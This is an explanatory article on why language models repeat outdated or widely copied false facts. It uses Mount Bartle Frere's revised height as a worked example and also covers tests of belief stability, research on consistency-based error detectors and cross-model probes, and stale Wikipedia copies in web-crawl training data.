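# Outdated and memorized errors as stable false beliefs in language models

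## What counts as a stable false belief in a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train these models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and the models learn many facts from it, as well as mistakes. Many of these mistakes are unstable, so asking the same question again produces a different wrong answer or the right one. Others recur every time, persist when the question is reworded, and affect the model's answers to related questions. "Stable false belief" is a working label for a false claim that a model repeats, applies, and maintains when challenged. The label does not imply that the model is conscious, and some philosophers and computer scientists object to the word "belief" altogether.

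### Three kinds of error

Some of these errors used to be correct. A superseded fact is a statement that was true until something newer replaced it, such as a former minister's name or last decade's census count. A model gives a stale answer when it presents a superseded fact as current.

Other errors were false from the start. Someone made a mistake, and people and programs copied it until the training text contained hundreds of documents making the same false claim. This is a form of duplication, a term that also covers exact copies of a page, whether or not the page is accurate.

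In an entity confusion, the model attaches a property of one person, place or thing to another. A possible example is LLMpedia's encyclopedia article *Bartle Frere*, which OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini generated without looking anything up. The article credits the first European ascent of Queensland's highest mountain to a Malcolm Fraser in the 1880s. Christie Palmerston made that climb in October 1886, and the best-known Malcolm Fraser was prime minister of Australia ninety years later. A single article can't show whether the error is stable, because the model might not produce the same name again.

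The kinds overlap. An outdated figure that hundreds of websites go on copying is a superseded fact and a case of duplication at once.

### From counts in the text to an answer

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model predicts text. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), passes them through a long series of computations called layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. In pre-training, the first phase of training, the developer gives the model the start of a real passage, has it predict the next token, and adjusts its parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, whether or not the passage is true.

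Suppose the same opening words occur 100 times in the training text, 75 times before answer A and 25 times before a conflicting answer B. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gives A the probability p and B the remainder, the total penalty is −75 log p − 25 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.75. A model that fits its training text perfectly therefore gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the occurrences, with old and new pages counted equally.

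Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, set up something close to this. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each that disagreed on either the university or the employer. They added 1,000 people with a single biography each, then further trained four small models on all the biographies. They also trained a control version of each model without the second biographies. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the two versions looked alike until roughly the last eight layers. In those layers, uncertainty rose in the version trained on conflicting biographies, as a noticeable share of the probability moved to competing answers, while the control kept converging on one answer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

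The share of the training text that gives an answer is only a first approximation to the share of the model's responses that give it, and sometimes a poor one. The same fact occurs in thousands of wordings, and the documents may not carry equal weight. In reviewing earlier work, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, mention a bias toward sources that look trustworthy as well as the effect of frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory documents tend to prefer the correct answer, which frequency alone would not explain. Fine-tuning, a second phase in which developers typically adjust the model toward answers that human raters like, changes the probabilities again.

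The software also needs a rule for choosing a token from the probabilities. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two rival answers, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1.

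Greedy decoding can make a model look far more certain than it is. If two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%, the model will in principle give the first every time, though *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026) lists near-ties and floating-point rounding among the reasons why outputs can vary even at temperature 0. An answer that never changes at temperature 0 shows which candidate is more likely, but not by how much.

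### Before and after the training cutoff

The training cutoff is the date after which the developer collected no more text. A superseded fact may have changed before or after that date, and the two cases need different explanations.

If a fact changed after the training cutoff, the model could not have learned the new value from its training text. The outdated answer is then the best one that text supports, and the fault, if there is one, is in giving it without a date or a warning. Models sometimes decline to answer instead. When Slocum and colleagues asked their baseline model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, about events after its cutoff, it declined about half the time and gave the cutoff as the reason.

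When a fact changed before the cutoff, the training text contained both the old and new values, so the model could have learned the new one. But pages with the old value had accumulated over the years. If a company keeps its headquarters in one city for nine years and moves a year before the cutoff, and 1,000 new web pages mention the address each year, the training text has 9,000 pages with the old city and 1,000 with the new one. This is true even if every page was correct when written, because the old pages stay online after the move. In practice, some of the new pages will also repeat the old address, which makes the ratio worse. Wording that reveals a date can help a model tell the old value from the new one, but many pages state a fact in the present tense without indicating when they were written.

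*DYNAMICQA* (2024), a test set of facts that stay fixed, change over time or depend on viewpoint, started from the expectation that models would spread probability across several competing answers for changeable facts. Such competition makes a model's answers vary. An outdated answer is stable only if the model gives it a much higher probability than the alternatives.

### Mount Bartle Frere

The height of Mount Bartle Frere, Queensland's highest mountain, shows how far ahead of the alternatives a false answer must be to count as a stable belief. The Queensland Department of Resources' *Survey Control Mark Report* (2024) describes a steel bolt in the rock of the south peak, whose height surveyors fixed by GPS at 1,611.204 m. This value, published on 22 July 2016, replaced the official figure of 1,622 m because the mountain had been remeasured, not because its height had changed. Hiking the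 World's walking guide *Hiking Mount Bartle Frere* (2022) recounts the revision and notes that many websites still give the old number, while the topographic map gives 1,595 m.

In July 2026, the Queensland tourism site's page *Mt. Bartle Frere* still gave the old figure of 1,622 metres for the maximum elevation. The regional tourism body, Tropical North Queensland, has a page with the same title that repeats the paragraph almost word for word, so a program collecting web text would find two copies of text that was written once. At least one online encyclopedia article gives 1,611 m in its summary box and 1,622 m in its opening sentence.

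Around the start of 2025, a blogger who had traced the survey record checked which height OpenAI's models gave for Mount Bartle Frere. The survey was years older than the models' training cutoffs, so both figures were available when they were trained. The first model tested was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a late and now historical member of the GPT-3 line. After the words "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" it produced "1" and a comma as separate tokens, so the next token determined which figure it gave. The probabilities for that token were 75.29% for "611", 23.68% for "622" and 0.13% for the next candidate, "613".

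The odds of the new figure over the old are 75.29 to 23.68, or about 3.2 to 1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these odds to 10.1 to 1, which gives the new figure, 1,611 m, a 91% share. If someone draws 15 answers at that temperature, the chance that all of them give 1,611 m is 0.91 to the 15th power, or about 24%. The table shows the same calculation for other splits.

| Split between the two answers | Leader's share at temperature 0.5 | Chance that 15 samples all give the leader, temperature 1 | The same, temperature 0.5 |
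|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 69% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 75 / 24 (GPT-3.5, the mountain) | 91% | 1.4% | 24% |
| 90 / 10 (the company that moved) | 98.8% | 21% | 83% |
| 99.3 / 0.7 (GPT-4o, the mountain) | 99.995% | 90% | 99.9% |

Agreement among samples is very sensitive to the share of pages that give the imaginary company's old address. If that share rises from three quarters to nine tenths, the chance that all the samples in a set agree rises from about one in four to about five in six. At nine tenths, the old address would therefore pass for a settled fact in most trials, even though a tenth of the pages contradict it.

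In the mountain's case, conflicting training data has not produced a stable error, because 1,622 m is the minority answer. At temperature 1, the older model would give it roughly one time in four, and another try would usually produce the right figure. The probabilities don't show how many pages gave each figure. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the new figure appeared three times as often in the training text or appeared in fewer but better sources.

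GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was much more lopsided, at 99.3% for the new height and 0.7% for the old one. When the blogger asked it 500 times at temperature 1, it gave the new height 494 times and the old one 6 times. But when the prompt began with an irrelevant sentence about having 1,622 dollars in a bank account, the old height of 1,622 m rose to 67.9% and the new one fell to 32.1%. That changed the odds by a factor of about 300. Greedy decoding would now give the wrong height every time, but 15 samples at temperature 0.5 would all agree on it only about 5% of the time, so the wrong answer is not stable. The blogger expected that a bank balance of 100,000 dollars would have no such effect, since no model has learned 100,000 m as a candidate height. That seems right, though the post does not report trying it.

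### Five tests of stability

The arithmetic above concerns the weakest test, which samples several answers to one question and checks whether they keep the same meaning. Wrong answers that do are self-consistent errors. The test takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the error persists when the question is asked another way.

A stricter test is to rephrase the question. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's criterion that a model has a belief if it consistently outputs the claim, or text of similar content, when asked about it directly. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly require that the measured belief stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did not fully meet this standard on the mountain's height. It ignored the bank balance and even described 1,622 m as an older figure,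 but when the blogger asked for a table of Australian states with their areas and maximum elevations, it gave 1,622 m for Queensland. The model may have tied the new height to the mountain's name and the old one to the state.

A harder test is to ask about the consequences of the claim without mentioning it. The neighbouring peak, Mount Bellenden Ker, is 1,593 m high. Asked for the difference in height between the two mountains, a model that has adopted the new height should answer 18 m, and one that uses the old height should answer 29 m. If a model states a claim only when asked directly, and the claim has no influence on calculations or plans that depend on it, the claim is closer to a stock phrase than a belief. Slocum and colleagues call this kind of influence generality and count it as one of three components of belief depth.

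The next test is to challenge the answer directly. A user can insist that it is wrong, a second model can argue against it over several turns, or the tester can tell the model to examine its own answer. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that fine-tuning on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, so a model may drop a claim under pressure only because it drops most claims under pressure. A fair test therefore has to challenge true answers in the same way and compare the results. The blogger's exchange with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, is an example of a model keeping a false answer when challenged. In one reply, o1 gave 1,611 m as a figure from some sources but kept 1,622 m as the height that the Queensland Government officially recognised. The government's own survey report gives the height as 1,611 m.

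The most demanding test examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the sentence from these activations, such as whether it is true. They often score such a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.0. If a probe that works well on ordinary facts also classifies a false claim as true, then the model represents that claim much as it represents the facts it knows.

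Probes can mislead, however. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had built, which told true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. The set contained no negations, and when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. They also describe a deeper problem. Training a probe requires statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and on such statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely accepted or easy to verify online, so the probe may have learned one of those instead. A copied error that appears on a thousand websites is also widely accepted. A probe that detects wide acceptance would label it true, and the tester would mistake this for evidence that the model believes it.

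The five tests do not form a strict hierarchy. One model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when they asked it to critique a text that stated it.

### Whether passing the tests amounts to belief

Even if an error passes all four behavioural tests, a sceptic can still deny that the model believes anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the underlying disagreement. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true: to assent to it, to be surprised when it turns out false, to accept what follows from it, and to rely on it in making plans. The tests check for some of these dispositions, so on this view passing them comes close to settling whether the model believes the error. Representationalists, who are probably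 the majority among philosophers of mind, hold that the believer must also have an internal representation with the right content that plays the right role. They treat the dispositions as evidence of belief, but evidence that can be misleading.

The fifth test answers only part of this. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that not every state that represents something is a belief. A belief is supposed to be true, and it is defective if it is false. A probe can show that a model's activations separate one group of sentences from another, but its classification accuracy does not establish whether those activations are subject to that standard.

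Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns more generally that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are, since a bare language model fundamentally just predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured reproduction, not truth, but it still produced animals that track the truth about some things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth as a means to predicting text. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that models could have beliefs, and they are open to finding that models have no representations of the required sort. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, similarly argue that models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive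 and the experimental techniques may not measure them even if they exist.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief about the case, from its answers to some prompts and used that number to predict its answers to the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, by a measure that extends AUROC beyond yes-or-no outcomes. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.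 The result is evidence against the idea that a capable model's answers are unrelated reactions to wording, though it does not carry over directly to recalled facts such as a mountain's height, because the models were judging uncertain cases. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this kind of predictability amounts to belief.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that no theory of belief is universally accepted. Stable errors can still be studied without one. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers the term "quasi-belief" for the state of a system whose behaviour an observer can interpret as belief, whether or not it is real belief. "Stable false belief" has the same modest sense here. It describes what a model does with a false claim and, where researchers have checked, how the model represents it. It is also a matter of degree,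 and an error that has survived only resampling should be called just a self-consistent error.

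## Wrong answers that stay the same in every sample

Much of the software that checks language models asks a model the same question several times and trusts an answer that the model repeats. Self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeats, pass this check. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such errors in open models and measured how well the usual error detectors find them.

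### How common the errors are

For each question, the model gave one greedy answer and 15 more sampled at temperature 0.5. A language-inference program then compared the answers in pairs and treated two as equivalent if each implied the other. A wrong greedy answer counted as a self-consistent error only if all 16 answers were equivalent. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers against a reference key, and a manual review of 300 grades found one mistake.

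Tan and colleagues tested nine models on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Five models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four were from Meta's Llama 3 series, with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Large models therefore make fewer mistakes than small ones, but resampling cannot expose a larger share of those mistakes.

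As the calculations for Mount Bartle Frere showed, an answer can appear in all 15 samples even if its probability isn't close to 1. The number of stable errors could therefore stay level across model sizes if a larger model corrects some of a smaller model's stable errors but gives more probability to other wrong answers, which then become stable. Tan and colleagues report totals and don't track individual questions across model sizes, so their counts can't confirm this.

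The share of errors that are stable depends on the questions and on how strict the test for stability is. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, were identical in all ten samples.

### Larger and newer models

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found many confident errors in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Students on a graduate course ran the model on questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, sampling 50 answers per question at temperature 1. In 77% of the runs, at least 80% of the samples agreed on one option, and that option was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers and was right slightly more often.

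Part of this agreement came from the position of the options in the list rather than from their scientific content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer kept the same content across the different orders only 56% of the time. Open-ended questions like those in TriviaQA don't have this problem.

Ding also ran a smaller check on three of Anthropic's Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. The samples are few, but the most consistent model was again not the most accurate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that extended reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma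 in LLMs* (2026) found that models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after allowing for benchmark performance.

On simple tasks, by contrast, the strongest models fail only some of the time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models elementary problems, such as counting the mugs in a photograph, and wrote each problem in four variants. Each of the top five models solved every problem at least once in 16 attempts spread over the variants, but on average they succeeded in all 16 attempts on only about 86% of the problems. So most of their failures were lapses in something they could do. But these tasks mainly test perception and rule-following, and a model that counts mugs unreliably may still repeat a memorised falsehood every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026)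 notes that earlier work showed that consistent errors exist but did not measure what fraction of all errors pass a consistency check.

### Why detectors miss them

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector. For each model they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones. In one set all the errors were inconsistent, and in the other all were self-consistent. The table gives the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, including two versions of a probe that also uses a second model.

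| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

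The simplest detector averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer and flags the answer as a possible error if the average is low. But an answer that recurs in every sample usually has a high probability, whether it is right or wrong. On SciQ, this detector scored 0.46 on Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing. Strong associations between words can also raise the probability of a false answer.

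Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the score. The model evaluates the answer with the same parameters that produced it, and the scores on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 across the four models in this part of the study. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls errors "delusions" when a model holds them with high confidence and maintains them when asked to reassess.

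Semantic entropy measures disagreement directly. The detector draws ten answers, groups them by meaning and calculates how widely they spread across the groups. If all ten fall into one group, the score is zero. If every self-consistent error scored zero, none could score higher than a correct answer. AUROC counts a tie as half, so the detector's AUROC would be half the share of correct answers that also scored zero, which is at most 0.5. The detector in the study drew fresh samples, which sometimes disagreed, so its actual AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. This failure follows almost entirely from the definition of a self-consistent error, so it is less informative than the other detectors' failures.

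The probes are the most informative case, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't prevent them from working. Tan and colleagues trained them on the activations at the last token of the answer. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the best probe that used only the answering model's activations scored 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.95 on inconsistent ones. This suggests that the activations for self-consistent errors usually differ from those for correct answers, but less than the activations for inconsistent errors do. Some of the difference between errors and correct answers may reflect the subject or difficulty of the questions, because Llama's probe did worse when Tan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other.

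In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested four detection scores on 16 models. They compared the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and then of answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed and answers that did not. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, none of the four scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers at the 5% level, but all four differed between stable and unstable answers. They conclude that detectors measure consistency instead of correctness. That fits the TruthfulQA results well, but on each of the two other main benchmarks, three of the four scores also differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers.

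### Adding a second model

To address this, Tan and colleagues use a cross-model probe. They pass the question and the first model's answer through a second model, the verifier, and train a separate probe on the verifier's activations. The final score is a weighted average, (1 − λ) times the first probe's score plus λ times the second's, with λ chosen to work best on validation data. The verifier only has to process an existing answer, so the method takes much less computation than generating ten or twenty new answers. Other researchers have trained probes specifically to find outdated facts.

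Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every comparison. The gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different datasets. The highest AUROC was 0.93, for Qwen2.5 14B on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier.

Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different series, but their results suggest that size matters more than series. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers on SciQ, the combined AUROC was 0.836 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen verifier and 0.845 with a Llama verifier of the same size. With the largest verifiers, it was 0.869 (Qwen, 72 billion) and 0.879 (Llama, 70 billion). Changing the series added about 0.01, and using the larger model added about 0.03. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the best value of λ was 1, so the 7B model's own probe contributed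 nothing. The simplest explanation is that the larger models can answer more of the questions correctly.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reached a similar view with 15 open models of up to 405 billion parameters. They had pairs of models judge the same claims, and they looked at how often both accepted the same false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same claim is

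p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim about 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping the original correlation but replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. The two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found, with one kind of probe, for pairs from the same family and from different families. In their data, the joint error rate was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

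A second model can also help detect errors without a trained probe. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this signal predicted correctness better than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 model pairs. Both methods work only if the second model has not learned the same error.

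### Whether models share their stable errors

Tan and colleagues describe self-consistent errors as often specific to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. If these errors came mainly from mistakes copied across the web, models from different companies should share them often, because their training text overlaps.

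The 9.6% figure is weaker evidence against the shared-text explanation than it appears, because it is the product of three quantities that Tan and colleagues don't report separately: how often Llama gets these questions wrong, how often its wrong answer is stable, and how often that stable answer matches Qwen's. If Llama got 40% of the questions wrong and half of those errors were stable, the overlap could be at most 20%, so 9.6% would mean that the stable errors match almost half the time. If Llama got 80% wrong and three quarters of those errors were stable, 9.6% would mean that they match only 16% of the time.

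The test's all-or-nothing rule also lowers the overlap. If a model has two candidate answers and one has 82% of the probability at temperature 1, that answer will be missing from at least one of the 15 samples at temperature 0.5 about half the time. Even the same model, tested twice, would therefore not reproduce its full list of self-consistent errors. But two models that independently invented wrong answers to open-ended trivia questions would seldom pick the same one, so an overlap of 9.6% is probably well above chance, though misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key could account for some of it.

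Llama also has five times as many parameters as Qwen, so it may have learned correct answers that appear on only a few pages. Qwen could then have learned an error from widely copied text while Llama, trained on much the same text, learned the correction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models have more errors in common when they are similar in size, and also when both are accurate. On a multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

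Unlike the 9.6% figure, these rates count only questions that both models got wrong, but they come from single answers to multiple-choice questions. Exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, so two models can choose the same one without having read the same false statement. The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

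Questions with a known faulty source give more direct evidence. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) compares published texts, such as EU laws, with their official corrections. The study asked five models 59 questions without giving them the documents. In 57% of the answers, the models gave neither version. But on three questions, all five gave the erroneous one. For example, all five answered that a particular test on plastics that touch food was not mandatory, which matches the uncorrected regulation. If each model had independently given the erroneous version at the average rate of 19%, all five would have given it on at least one question in only about one in sixty runs of the study. However, some questions may have had an obvious wrong guess, and "not mandatory" could be one.

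*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of ten models on Australian clinical policy, traced some wrong answers to their sources. Of 153 wrong answers that could be classified, 66% gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% gave a rule from another country, and 12% gave a value that appeared in no rule. Answers with a source are easier to classify than invented ones, so the first two shares probably overstate the role of existing documents. The test did not establish which of these errors recur in every sample.

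The evidence makes it unlikely that most of Qwen2.5 14B's stable errors are ones that models of every size learn from web text, though shared text could still cause a substantial part of them. A better test would compare two equally large models from different developers on open-ended questions and count matching answers only where both models are consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues mention common misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes, and suggest controlled experiments to separate them.

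### Other wordings and other questions

Ganesh and colleagues also measured whether errors persist when the prompt changes. On TruthfulQA, most of the models' errors persisted across versions of the prompt. On Med-HALT, a medical test, many more answers changed, and several models gave different answers in different versions to more than half the questions.

This contrast would be expected if widespread misconceptions produce stable errors and ignorance produces guesses. But the two tests varied the prompt differently. For TruthfulQA, Ganesh and colleagues reordered the worked examples before the question, while for Med-HALT they reordered the answer options. Ding's shuffling experiment suggests that reordering the options is more disruptive, so part of the contrast may come from this difference in method.

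Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose classifying confident wrong answers by whether any change at inference time, without further training or added information, produces the right answer. They vary the wording, the instructions and the decoding settings. If at least one variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels, though another paraphrase can always reveal that a supposed confabulation was a semantic illusion.

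Confabulations and self-consistent errors are different categories. A model that names a new wrong birthplace each time is confabulating, but its error is not self-consistent. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 16 samples, but the right one when the question is reworded, is making an error that is both self-consistent and a semantic illusion. It can do this with high confidence. *HACK* (2025) found that when models answered incorrectly despite knowing the correct answer, they were highly certain in between 9% and 43% of cases.

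Kim, Gal and colleagues applied their labels to Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. Among the wrong answers, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed. So the model stopped making most of the errors that no rewording could correct, at least in some variants, when the prompt explicitly allowed it not to answer. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, while other methods corrected almost none.

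In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein also compared different questions that depend on the same information. GPT-4o made the same mistakes regardless of the exact phrasing or language of the prompt, but its answers were often inconsistent when the information was requested in a substantially different way. By the tests of stability described earlier, these mistakes survive rephrasing but often do not carry over to questions about their consequences. Wolfram and Schein suggest that GPT-4o's answers may not come from a single model of the world. An error can therefore look firmly established to anyone who only translates or rewords the question, even if the model does not rely on it elsewhere.

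## Old Wikipedia versions in web crawls

Wikipedia stores every past version of its articles with a date, so researchers can check which version a language model's knowledge resembles most. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested a range of open models and found that several best matched Wikipedia as it was three or more years before their training data ended. They introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the best-matching version, as opposed to the reported cutoff, which the developer states. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and for a newspaper. Much of these models' training text is public, so Cheng and colleagues could also count the old and new versions in it, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can count how often each of the two heights of Mount Bartle Frere appears in OpenAI's training data.

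### Perplexity over dated versions

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Perfect prediction gives 1. A passage that occurred many times in the training text usually has a low perplexity.

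Cheng and colleagues downloaded monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they averaged the values after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%, because an article sometimes turns into a redirect page for a month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff.

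Cheng and colleagues rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1 because perplexities of unrelated models aren't comparable. The rescaling hides how large the differences between months are. Many of the curves also have a broad trough instead of a sharp minimum, and they advise treating the effective cutoff as a spread of dates. But the minimum stayed in the same place across model sizes in the two families they checked, and samples of 100 articles gave much the same result as all 5,000.

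They also tested the method on New York Times articles, which mostly don't change after publication. For models with web data ending in 2020, perplexity rose on articles from early 2020 onwards, as expected. When a source has no older versions, the effective cutoff roughly matches the actual end of the data.

### Three training sets, three results

Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J are open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets. The Pile includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its makers repeated three times. All three models had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from that month.

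RedPajama, an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's first Llama models (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024), gave a very different result. The model trained on it matched Wikipedia as of mid-2019, even though the data includes a Wikipedia dump from 20 March 2023. That dump supplies 24 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens, or 2%. Another 88% comes from Common Crawl, which regularly publishes new snapshots of the web, and many of the crawled pages are copies of Wikipedia articles.

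To count these copies, Cheng and colleagues built a search index over nearly 4 trillion tokens from several training sets. They searched for the opening of each article, took the ten best matches, and kept those that differed from some version of the article by less than 20% of their characters. They assigned each match to the month of the closest version. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the matches were from before 2023, and perplexity was lowest around the dates when the crawled copies were concentrated. The limit of ten matches means the count misses some copies of the most copied articles.

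RefinedWeb, another training set, excludes every page from wikipedia.org so that developers can add a clean copy of Wikipedia separately. FalconRW, a model trained only on RefinedWeb, still had low perplexity on Wikipedia versions from late 2019 to early 2021, with a minimum around January 2020, although the crawls ran to February 2023. It had learned Wikipedia articles from other sites that republish them. Blocking wikipedia.org doesn't remove these copies, and a site that copied an article in 2019 may never update it.

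Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) note in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that the difficulty of predicting web text varies considerably by year. They correct for this by subtracting the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of a model trained on text from the same year as the test. Cheng and colleagues have no such baseline, so difficulty may shift some of their minima. It can't explain why the minima fell in different years for different models, though, because every model was tested on the same articles.

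### Why old copies outnumber the current version

A Common Crawl snapshot's date is when the crawler collected its pages, many of which are much older. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the ages of pages in C4, a training set made from the April 2019 snapshot, by looking up when the Internet Archive first recorded each of a million page addresses. About 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, but a noticeable number were 10 to 20 years old at the time of the crawl.

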